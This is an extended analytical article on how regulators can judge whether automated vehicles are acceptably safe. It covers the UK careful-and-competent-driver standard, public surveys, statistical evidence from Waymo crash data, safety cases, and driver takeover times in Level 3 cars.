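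Examiners can test behaviour before a vehicle is authorised. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval agency have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane keeping, and defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the national training programme for examiners. The public also talks about good driving in terms of behaviour. Statistics still have a role after authorisation, because ministers must report every year on whether the vehicles are achieving the Act's two aims.

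The weakest step in the department's argument is the inference that vehicles behaving like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. A driving test works for people partly because the examiner can assume abilities that the test does not check. A candidate who notices a pedestrian in the rain will also recognise one carrying a ladder, but a machine might not. The department itself expects automated vehicles to do some parts of driving differently from people and to introduce different risks. The imaginary fleet with seven deaths a year might therefore pass every behavioural test, and officials would discover the shortfall in safety only once enough people had been hurt.

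The proposals are not yet final. The Department for Transport closed the consultation on 9 September 2026 and by early December appeared not to have published a response. The minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final statement would come before it for approval in 2027. ITS UK, the trade body for transport technology, supported the draft as a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

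### Should the standard be higher?

The Act allows a standard of safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent drivers, and ministers chose "equivalent". In its 2022 report, the Law Commission considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. Everyone it consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents favoured it and 39% opposed it.

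Those who want a higher standard argue that careful and competent driving is too low a bar for a machine that can look in every direction and never gets tired. The Department for Transport received 80 responses to its call for evidence, and its summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says respondents drew comparisons with rail and aviation, where people expect far more than they do of motorists. Some respondents feared that a modest standard would reduce public acceptance.

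The department opposes a standard "higher than careful and competent" partly because nobody has a measurable definition of it. Many of the behaviours that respondents listed for such a driver were ones that others had listed for a careful and competent driver. A stricter British standard could also add requirements beyond the UN's, which would delay deployment and the expected reduction in casualties. One respondent thought that very cautious vehicles might provoke other road users to drive aggressively.

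The argument about delay also counts against the standard the department chose. If postponing a better-than-average fleet leads to more deaths, ministers should accept the imaginary fleet with seven deaths, which their standard excludes. They need another reason to set the standard at the careful and competent driver, and the best one is probably that international rules already use it.

A stricter rule need not define a better human driver, which is hard to do. Ministers could require a vehicle to match the careful and competent driver, and then require every further reasonably practicable precaution. This would suit the extra sensor in the example. It would also lead to arguments about costs, and a manufacturer approved abroad could object to extra British requirements.

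Some respondents thought that how safety is assessed mattered more than how high the standard is set. They objected to relying on manufacturers' own safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and contrasted this with how governments license drivers and regulate medicines. Others called "absence of unreasonable risk" too vague to apply, and saw a possible conflict with the Act's phrase "acceptably safe". Another proposal was to judge the quality of the design, engineering and testing before launch, and to compare vehicles with human drivers later, when there is enough data. The UN's safety management audits resemble the pre-launch part of this proposal.

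### What the public will accept

The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops to find out what people thought of the standard. *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes the workshops, which involved 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the area around the rural Norfolk village of Acle. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. Participants questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios, and filled in surveys before and after.

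| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles? | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Support nearly doubled, mostly because fewer people were unsure. But the participants had seen a chart that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving, and the researchers found that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. They still disagreed about how high it was. One participant in Stirling wanted automated vehicles to be better than the top 5% of drivers, while another thought that half of all drivers were careful and competent. No one in the Leicester group of non-drivers thought that most drivers met that standard.

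The researchers recommended criteria making clear that the benchmark matches only the very best drivers. The draft principles, published three months later, say only that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one. Some of the 72.6% may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the one ministers proposed. The participants were not a representative sample, so the percentages show how their opinions changed and do not estimate national support.

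A survey by the consultancy DG Cities in December 2024 did use a representative sample, of 1,000 people in the UK. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports how many would be willing to use an automated vehicle at different levels of safety:

| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
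| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

On these figures, fewer than half of people would ride in a vehicle that only just meets the British standard. Survey answers are an imperfect guide to behaviour, though, and willingness to ride in a robotaxi differs from willingness to share a street with one. People who refused the car in the first row may also not have realised that a car slightly less safe than a careful driver could still be much safer than an average one.

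People also underestimate how dangerous the roads already are. Official figures show that 29,711 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. Of those surveyed, 92% guessed too low, and the average guess was 11,402. A person who underestimates the harm from human drivers may see little reason to accept any risk from a machine. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for the widespread introduction of automated vehicles almost doubled when respondents were told to expect 10% fewer deaths and serious injuries instead of no change.

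Whether people accept a risk may depend as much on who assesses it as on its size. Of the 84 workshop participants, 35 said they would most trust independent certification or audit, 16 real-world safety data, and 11 a comparison with a careful and competent driver, which is the standard itself. Several groups distrusted information from manufacturers. Other research by DG Cities, reported in TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems*, found that over half the UK public wanted an independent regulator or a government body to oversee safety, and only 30% trusted manufacturers to assess themselves.

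### Who signs for the risk?

The state accepts the risk of ordinary driving one driver at a time, by issuing licences, and holds each driver accountable afterwards. The UK Government has acknowledged in a policy paper that self-driving vehicles need new ways to hold their developers and operators accountable. Countries divide the decision about acceptable risk in different ways, and British military aviation differs from all of them.

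| System | Who argues that the risk is acceptable | Who accepts it before use |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, if it enters into force | Manufacturer | The approval authority of one country, whose approval the others recognise |
| European Union | Manufacturer | A national approval authority |
| Great Britain | Manufacturer, and the company seeking authorisation | The Vehicle Certification Agency, using principles set by ministers |
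| United States | Manufacturer | The manufacturer itself, subject to state rules |
| British military aviation | Engineers and commanders | A named senior officer, the duty holder |

In Britain, a self-driving vehicle needs two approvals before launch. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that the first, type approval, covers the vehicle's technical standards. The second, authorisation, decides whether it can drive itself safely and legally. A company remains responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet that test.

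A robotaxi service in London also needs local consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consent, including congestion, accessibility and passengers' personal safety as well as road danger. Local officials can therefore consider whether robotaxis would replace car or train journeys, which they could not learn from examining a single vehicle.

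In the United States, companies do not need federal approval before deploying autonomous vehicles. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover areas such as brakes and crash protection but include no test of how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate after deployment and order a recall. Some states, including California, require permits, so a company may need permission in one state but not in another.

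Federal officials moved towards the UN approach during 2026 without adding an approval stage. In January, the United States told the UN working party that it planned to publish the draft global regulation for public comment, and in June it voted for the final text. In October, NHTSA sent the UN group on automated driving a list of potential chapters that included safety cases and safety management systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The United States could require manufacturers to write safety cases and still let them certify their own vehicles, because the 1998 agreement does not oblige countries to set up an approval authority.

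The main argument for self-certification is speed. Nolte and colleagues note that European regulators have to write enabling rules before a new system can enter the market, which can put European industry at a competitive disadvantage. The drawback of self-certification is that nobody outside the company has to find the residual risk acceptable before other road users are exposed to it.

In British military aviation, an officer called a duty holder is personally responsible for the risk to life from the flying under their command, including the decision to accept it. The Ministry of Defence introduced duty holders after an inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people. If the duty holder is not satisfied that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, they must stop the activity or refer the decision to someone more senior.

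Civil approval leaves the acceptance of risk less explicit. An authority that approves an automated car certifies that the manufacturer has met the requirements, but nobody has to sign a statement that seven deaths a year are acceptable. Requiring a named officer to accept the risk would make the decision harder to avoid, but the military model does not transfer easily. A military duty holder commands the people and aircraft involved and can ground them the same day, whereas the head of a vehicle approval agency commands no fleet. Some of the risk also falls on pedestrians, who, unlike service personnel, have not joined the organisation that accepts it.

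### When the average improves and some people lose

All five criteria can hide an unequal distribution of risk. Suppose that, of the 10 people average human drivers would kill, 6 would be vehicle occupants and 4 would be pedestrians or cyclists. The robotaxis kill 2 occupants and 5 pedestrians or cyclists. Total deaths fall from 10 to 7, so the fleet is safer than present traffic, but people outside the vehicles are worse off. Most of the benefit goes to passengers, who chose to ride, and the added risk falls on people who had no say.

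One reply is that every life counts equally. Rejecting the fleet would save one pedestrian or cyclist but lose four vehicle occupants, whose families could fairly ask why their relatives counted for less. This argument is strong if regulators can only accept or reject the fleet, but they usually have other options. They could require lower speeds where many people walk, or better detection of cyclists, before they accept a trade between groups. Such measures might save some of the five without endangering passengers.

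A limit on individual risk, like the Health and Safety Executive's, gives a second kind of protection. The average risk across 5 million residents may differ greatly from the risk to a street sweeper who works beside the robotaxi depot. If that person's yearly risk of death from the fleet exceeded 1 in 10,000, the executive's guideline for the public would rule it out, however many lives the fleet saved elsewhere. But the limit stops only extreme cases. It would still allow a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, which is about 36 times the regional average.

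The sixth British principle addresses the problem directly, stating that a vehicle should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". In the accompanying explanation, the Department for Transport goes further, saying that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. This appears to rule out any increase in risk to a group, whereas the principle allows one that is not disproportionate. Respondents to the call for evidence largely supported a principle on fairness between road users, but none of the 65 organisations that responded was classed as a disability group.

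A strict rule that no group of road users may face a higher risk would be difficult to apply. The more finely officials divide road users, the more likely some small group will appear worse off by chance, and the rule could then block a fleet that saves many lives. Before authorisation there are no casualty figures to compare, so examiners would have to test for unequal treatment directly, for instance by checking whether the vehicle detects wheelchair users as early as it detects other pedestrians.

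The trade-off may also be rare. The department cites figures from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, that show large reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. But these figures come from one company in American cities, and injury crashes could fall for pedestrians as a whole while rising for some of them.

Nolte and colleagues would widen the comparison further, because they define harm as damage to the things people value, which include mobility as well as physical safety. A blind person might face slightly more danger as a pedestrian but also be able to travel alone by car for the first time. Whether that is a fair exchange depends partly on how that person weighs the two, which a casualty table doesn't show. The draft principles do not mention such exchanges or define "disproportionate". In the imaginary region, deaths among pedestrians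 and cyclists rise by 25%, from four to five, and an official could not tell from the draft whether that is disproportionate.

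## Can the residual risk be measured well enough to be accepted?

Officials can apply a numerical risk limit only if they can estimate the system's risk. The risk of death is hard to estimate because even ordinary drivers rarely kill anyone. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the US rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would take about 8,000 years to reach one death. A fleet can therefore drive a long way without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

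### How far must a fleet drive?

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of F deaths per mile. The probability that the fleet drives a given distance without a death is then e^(−F × miles). A regulator who wants confidence C that the true rate is below F needs a distance so long that a fleet as dangerous as F would get through it without a death only with probability 1 − C:

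e^(−F × miles) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

miles = −ln(1 − C) / F.

For 95% confidence, the required distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 294 million miles. For 99% confidence, it is 451 million miles. The required distance increases as human drivers become safer. At the higher rate of 1.10 in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), which covers all of 2025, 272 million miles would be enough for 95% confidence.

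Any death along the way lengthens the distance, and a small improvement over human drivers is much harder to demonstrate than a large one.

| What happens, or what the fleet is like | Miles needed for 95% confidence that it beats 1.02 |
|---|---|
| No deaths | 294 million |
| One death | 465 million |
| Two deaths | 617 million |
| The fleet is really 20% safer than human drivers | About 14 billion |

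The last row assumes that the regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Over 14 billion miles, average drivers would kill about 144 people and the safer fleet about 115. That difference of 29 deaths is larger than the chance variation in the human total, which is typically about 12 in either direction. Over one billion miles, the difference would be two deaths, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

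Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the fatality rate of the time, they got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 mph. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before launch.

Fleets have since driven that far, mostly with paying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so the company added about 100 million in six months. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that Apollo Go, a Chinese operator, announced in February that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles.

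### Can anyone compare deaths yet?

Waymo's cars were involved in fatal crashes over those miles. In January 2025, according to the tracking site Humanoid Liability, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as it was turning off the road to park. The rider landed in front of another car and later died in hospital. Neither death looks like Waymo's fault, but a fair comparison must include both because the human figures include every fatal crash, whoever caused it.

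The national death rate is a poor benchmark for an autonomous fleet. It includes motorways and country roads, and it counts each death once, although the average crash in US police reports involves 1.8 vehicles. If an operator counts every fatal crash its cars are in, it needs a human rate compiled in the same way.

*Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a fatal-crash rate for human drivers in the urban areas where Waymo ran driverless cars. The IIHS is a research body funded by American insurers. Between 2021 and 2024, human drivers in those areas covered about 222 billion miles off the freeways and were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

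At this rate, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, while Waymo was in two. But drivers who average six would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 95% standard. With two fatal crashes, Waymo would have needed about 286 million miles to meet it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) then reported that a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. If that crash counts too, Waymo would need about 352 million miles. These estimates are rough because the human rate comes from whole urban areas and slightly earlier years. Waymo also says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it publishes no separate comparison of them.

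### What the newest crash data show

Less severe crashes are frequent enough for a comparison with human drivers. Waymo compares its crash record through June 2026 with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, excluding freeways.

| Outcome | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
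| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its totals of crashes avoided. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crash count, not uncertainty in the human rate.

The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404, 7 with pedestrians where they would have had 93, and 9 with cyclists where they would have had 65. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 88, and human drivers would have had 169. In most of the 88, a human driver probably hit the Waymo from behind. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off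 an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light.

Britain's consultation on safety principles cited older evidence from 56.7 million Waymo miles to January 2025 and an insurance study of 25.3 million miles. The first dataset is now nearly five times as large and shows the same pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that intersection crashes already showed the largest reduction at 56.7 million miles. The insurance study, by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, seems to have no larger successor. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of new cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The study is useful because liability claims do not depend on whether anyone called the police.

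The study by Teoh and colleagues is the most useful addition because it is independent of Waymo. Robotaxi companies had to report even minor crashes of the kind human drivers often leave unreported. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They found that 22% would at least possibly have been reported. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%).

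### Objections to the figures

The choice of human benchmark affects the estimated benefit more than chance does. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Much of the difference probably comes from two adjustments that Waymo makes. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, and it adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and make no allowance for unreported crashes. Both approaches are defensible, and both favour Waymo, by 90% and 76% respectively. The size of the benefit is therefore less certain than the intervals suggest, though its direction is not in much doubt.

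Both also compare Waymo with drivers as they are, including drunk and distracted ones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Any regulator using the careful and competent driver standard faces the same problem. As a rough check, if sober, attentive drivers crashed at half the average rate, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 64%, and the 68% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found for crashes of all severities would shrink to 36%.

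Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Both comparisons exclude freeways for human drivers as well as for Waymo, which addresses the largest mismatch, but others remain. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow. Not adjusting for time of day may make Waymo look worse, because late-night driving is more dangerous and 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for humans.

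Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look better. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 Waymos, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good reply, but trips without passengers also add traffic. By Waymo's figures, the fleet reduces injuries overall if at least 18% of its miles replace miles that people would otherwise have driven.

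Critics also object that Waymo supplies much of the data. Federal rules require it to report crashes, but it publishes its mileage voluntarily, and even the IIHS researchers had to rely on that mileage. Still, Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to make no reduction look like an 82% reduction. Insurers want other data before they price automated miles differently. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that a US insurers' association is asking for figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs.

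A less obvious gap is that Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match police records. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways took a wrong route onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a live lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV steering round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the comparison excludes the crash. Yarin and Anand (2026) argue more broadly in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for the passenger without the car hitting anything.

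None of this evidence applies to other companies. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in 2023, because adequate mileage data were not public. Tesla redacts descriptions of what happened from its crash reports. China publishes no crash data, so Apollo Go's 118 million miles support no conclusion about its safety.

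### Why updates and new cities weaken old evidence

The mileage formula assumes the fleet has a constant crash rate. Waymo has changed its software and vehicles many times over 271 million miles, and changes to how the car brakes or what it recognises can alter that rate. When they do, a slightly different system drove the earlier miles.

At its recent pace, Waymo covers 10 million miles in under three weeks. Average human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo at its usual rate would have about 7, so a new release that drove no better than people would soon be noticeable. Serious injuries take longer to assess, because average drivers would have only about two such crashes in 10 million miles, and 12% of the time they would have none. If the company issues another release before enough miles accumulate, there will never be good statistics on serious injuries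 for the earlier one.

Waymo defends combining its releases by arguing that researchers do the same with older technology, for example when they pool several manufacturers' automatic braking systems. Its growth also means that recent miles dominate the total. Subtracting earlier totals from later ones roughly isolates the newest miles. With data to December 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, or 35 fewer, which implies 3 crashes where 38 were expected. Six months later, the total was still 3, where 58 were expected. The latest 100 million miles thus seem to have added no serious-injury crashes, where average drivers would have had about 20, though Waymo leaves cases out of this category until it obtains the police report.

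Crash totals can still hide a particular fault. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA asked in November 2026 whether a 2025 update had prevented Waymo vehicles from passing stopped school buses, because most of the incidents came after the update.

When Waymo moves to a new city, the same driver faces different roads. Its injury rate varies fairly little between its five areas, from 0.52 crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. This is some reason to expect a similar rate in the next city, but only if that city resembles these. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles gave convincing evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than average drivers, but not that it has fewer serious-injury crashes. It had about 7 injury crashes there, against 56 expected for average drivers. It had no serious-injury crashes, but average drivers would also have had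 none about 15% of the time over that distance.

Insurers have long faced the same difficulty with new customers, and use credibility weighting to deal with it. Applied to a new city, the method averages the city's own record with the record elsewhere, giving the local record more weight as it grows. If a fleet has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in its old cities and 1.2 in its first months in a new one, a 30% weight on the new city gives an estimate of 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.85. Choosing the weight requires a judgement about how alike the cities are, and early on there is little local data to test that judgement.

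### How a safety case combines the evidence

Before launch a developer has no driverless miles to point to, and after each major change it has few, so it has to argue from other evidence. Under York's SACE guidance, every branch of the safety case has to end in some. Four kinds usually contribute:

- Simulation covers huge numbers of rare situations, but only as well as the simulator represents them.
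- Track tests use real brakes and sensors, in a few staged situations.
- Road driving includes things nobody thought to stage, but dangerous ones come up rarely.
- Audits check whether the company's procedures are sound and its staff follow them. They do not measure how the car drives.

Here is part of an invented case, for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
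| Claim | Within its operating limits, the car fails to avoid such a pedestrian at most once in 10,000 avoidable encounters |
| Argument | It slows near parked vans, detects the person early enough, and brakes hard enough |
| Evidence from simulation | 10 failures in 100,000 simulated encounters |
| Evidence from the track | No failures in 300 runs with a moving dummy, with stopping distances that match the simulator's |
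| Evidence from the road | Over 5 million miles, the car slowed near parked vans as the simulator predicted |
| Evidence from audit | The simulated software was the version that the company will release |

The track result cannot support the claim alone. By the same formula as for miles, 300 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%, a hundred times the rate claimed. The track runs are meant to show that the simulator's brakes and sensors behave like real ones, so that simulation can provide the number of runs needed to support the claim.

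It is uncertain whether the failure rate in simulation matches the rate on real roads. Suppose the simulator leaves out low sun on a wet road, which occurs in 2% of real encounters, and the car fails in 5% of those. The true failure rate is then about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the claimed rate. Running another million simulations would not reveal this, because they would leave out the same condition.

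Burton and Herd, in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning* (2023), suggest looking for such gaps in what an argument asserts without support about its context, evidence and inferences. In the example, the context is the list of conditions the simulator has to cover, which omits the low sun. The evidence would be weak if engineers had tuned the software on the same encounters they later used to test it. The inference would fail if slowing near vans in normal traffic were a poor predictor of braking for a child. Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument for a machine-learning component needs qualitative reasoning as well as measurements. An assessor who sees only the 100,000 simulations cannot judge how much they leave out.

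Waymo similarly uses a safety case to decide whether a release is ready, then uses crash data to test whether that process can be trusted. In earlier work, it simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the kinds of crash that people have. A machine may cause other kinds, for example by stopping on a freeway because its route has left its operating limits.

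### Deploy early, or wait?

The argument for early deployment is that people die on the roads while safer vehicles are being developed. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The imaginary fleet kills 7 people a year where average motorists would kill 10. If it replaces only those motorists' journeys, and its software improves enough to save one more life each year, it kills 7, 6 and 5 people in its first three years, or 18 in all. If deployment waits three years for the better version, the motorists kill 30 people in that time, 12 more than the fleet would have.

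But the argument depends on the figure of 7, which nobody knows before launch. Suppose officials think there is a 70% chance that the fleet would kill 7 people a year and a 30% chance that it would kill 20. The expected number of deaths is then 10.9 a year, so launching the whole fleet would be slightly worse than letting the motorists keep driving.

In a staged launch that starts with a tenth of the fleet, the bad outcome would be one extra death a year instead of ten. At the IIHS rate for human drivers, those vehicles would have about 12 injury crashes a month if they were as safe as average drivers and about 25 if they were twice as dangerous. Officials could see the difference within a month or two and stop the expansion if the rate is too high.

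Injury rates can be used to estimate death rates only if a fleet that kills more people also injures more. The disagreement is mainly about this assumption, which can fail. In 2023, another vehicle knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. No count of minor collisions would have predicted that. Shared software can also make many cars fail at once, a risk the mileage formula leaves out because it treats crashes as independent. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026 Apollo Go's cars appeared to shut down and stop all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have followed.

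People who would wait also point out that pedestrians have not agreed to take part in the experiment, and that one bad crash can set back the safer companies too. Teoh and colleagues observe that two crashes, Cruise's and a fatal one involving an Uber test vehicle in 2018, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. However, waiting limits the evidence developers can collect. They can run simulations and drive with a supervisor on board, but the supervisor intervenes when things go wrong, so those miles show only indirectly what the car would have done alone.

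For an operator with Waymo's record, expansion in stages looks better than a halt, even though the figures on deaths are not yet conclusive. This reasoning does not apply to a company that publishes neither its mileage nor usable crash reports, because outsiders could not tell whether its fleet was killing 7 people a year or 20. Early deployment under monitoring therefore depends on a reporting rule that the United States does not have. Teoh and colleagues recommend such a rule, which would require every operator to report its miles by month and location and say whether anyone was supervising the car.

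## How well can a person take over from a machine?

Waymo's crash record comes from cars that never require a passenger to drive. A Level 3 car can require the person in the driving seat to take over, so part of its residual risk depends on how quickly and how well that person responds. Researchers usually measure takeover time, the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first effective action, which averages two or three seconds. But drivers can act that quickly before they understand the traffic around them, and some take far longer.

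### From the alarm to steady control

Suppose a driver on a motorway is reading a message when an alarm sounds because roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The driver has to notice the alarm, look up, work out where the other vehicles are and how fast they are moving, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then do it. The driver then needs time to settle back into steady driving. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues describe a similar series of mental and physical stages in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*. The steps overlap, and a driver in a hurry may brake first and check the mirrors afterwards.

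The table gives rough times for these steps and the distance a car covers during each one. The distance in metres is the time in seconds multiplied by the speed in km/h and divided by 3.6.

| Point reached | Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 s | 8 m | 18 m |
| Hands are on the wheel | 1.5 s | 25 m | 54 m |
| First effective action | 2.72 s | 45 m | 98 m |
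| Driver has looked in the mirrors | 3 s | 50 m | 108 m |
| Driver knows where the other cars are | 7–12 s | 117–200 m | 253–433 m |
| Driver can judge their speeds | 20 s or more | 333 m or more | 722 m or more |
| Steering is steady again | 35–40 s | 583–667 m | 1,264–1,444 m |

These times come from several experiments with different people and tasks, so they don't describe one driver's progress. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a 2013 simulator study for the eye, hand and mirror times.

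A working Level 3 car keeps driving after it sounds the alarm, so the distances show how far ahead it must detect a problem. To give seven seconds' notice at 130 km/h, it must detect the closed lane from 253 metres away, and Lu and colleagues point out that the limited range of a forward-facing radar can make long warnings impossible. If the obstacle is stationary, the car may do better to brake by itself. Braking firmly on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, it could stop from 130 km/h in about 93 metres, which is less than the 98 metres the average driver covers before doing anything effective.

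### The average driver and the slow ones

The figure of 2.72 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Participants near the fast end had to brake when a prominent red stop sign appeared, while those at the slow end had a 60-second countdown.

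Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which shows what speeds drivers up or slows them down.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a hands-free task | +0.29 s |
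| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The rows on closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration are each based on five studies or fewer. Age had no consistent effect, although several of the experiments compared people in their twenties with people aged about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

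As the first row shows, drivers who have more time before they must take over respond more slowly, using the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger, because people respond fastest when a crash is close. In several of the pooled experiments, drivers responded quickly but dangerously, braking hard or steering violently. A manufacturer therefore can't show that its handovers are safe just by reporting an average takeover time of two seconds.

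The slowest drivers matter more for safety than the average one. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people use an automated car in a simulator, sometimes watching the system and sometimes reading a newspaper. The car asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, as it might before a motorway exit. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Over to You, Automation*, 2017), and their times were longer and more varied when they were reading. The driver who took 25.7 seconds was under no pressure and may have been able to respond sooner, but a system that allowed ten seconds would have run out of time before they took over. *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) therefore advises designers to consider the range of times and not just the average.

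Experiments of this size cannot measure very rare failures. Many takeover studies have about 20 participants. If all 20 take over in time, the formula used for crash-free miles gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of drivers would fail. If all 4,556 participants in the meta-analysis had taken over in time, the failure rate could still be up to about 1 in 1,500. But some people in these experiments never reacted, and the published averages leave them out.

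In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and also concluded that takeover times are skewed, with a substantial minority of drivers needing much longer than the mean. Researchers have often tested a time budget, the time between the takeover request and the system's limit, of seven seconds. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves drivers with poor situation awareness and may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. The studies they compared recommended time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds.

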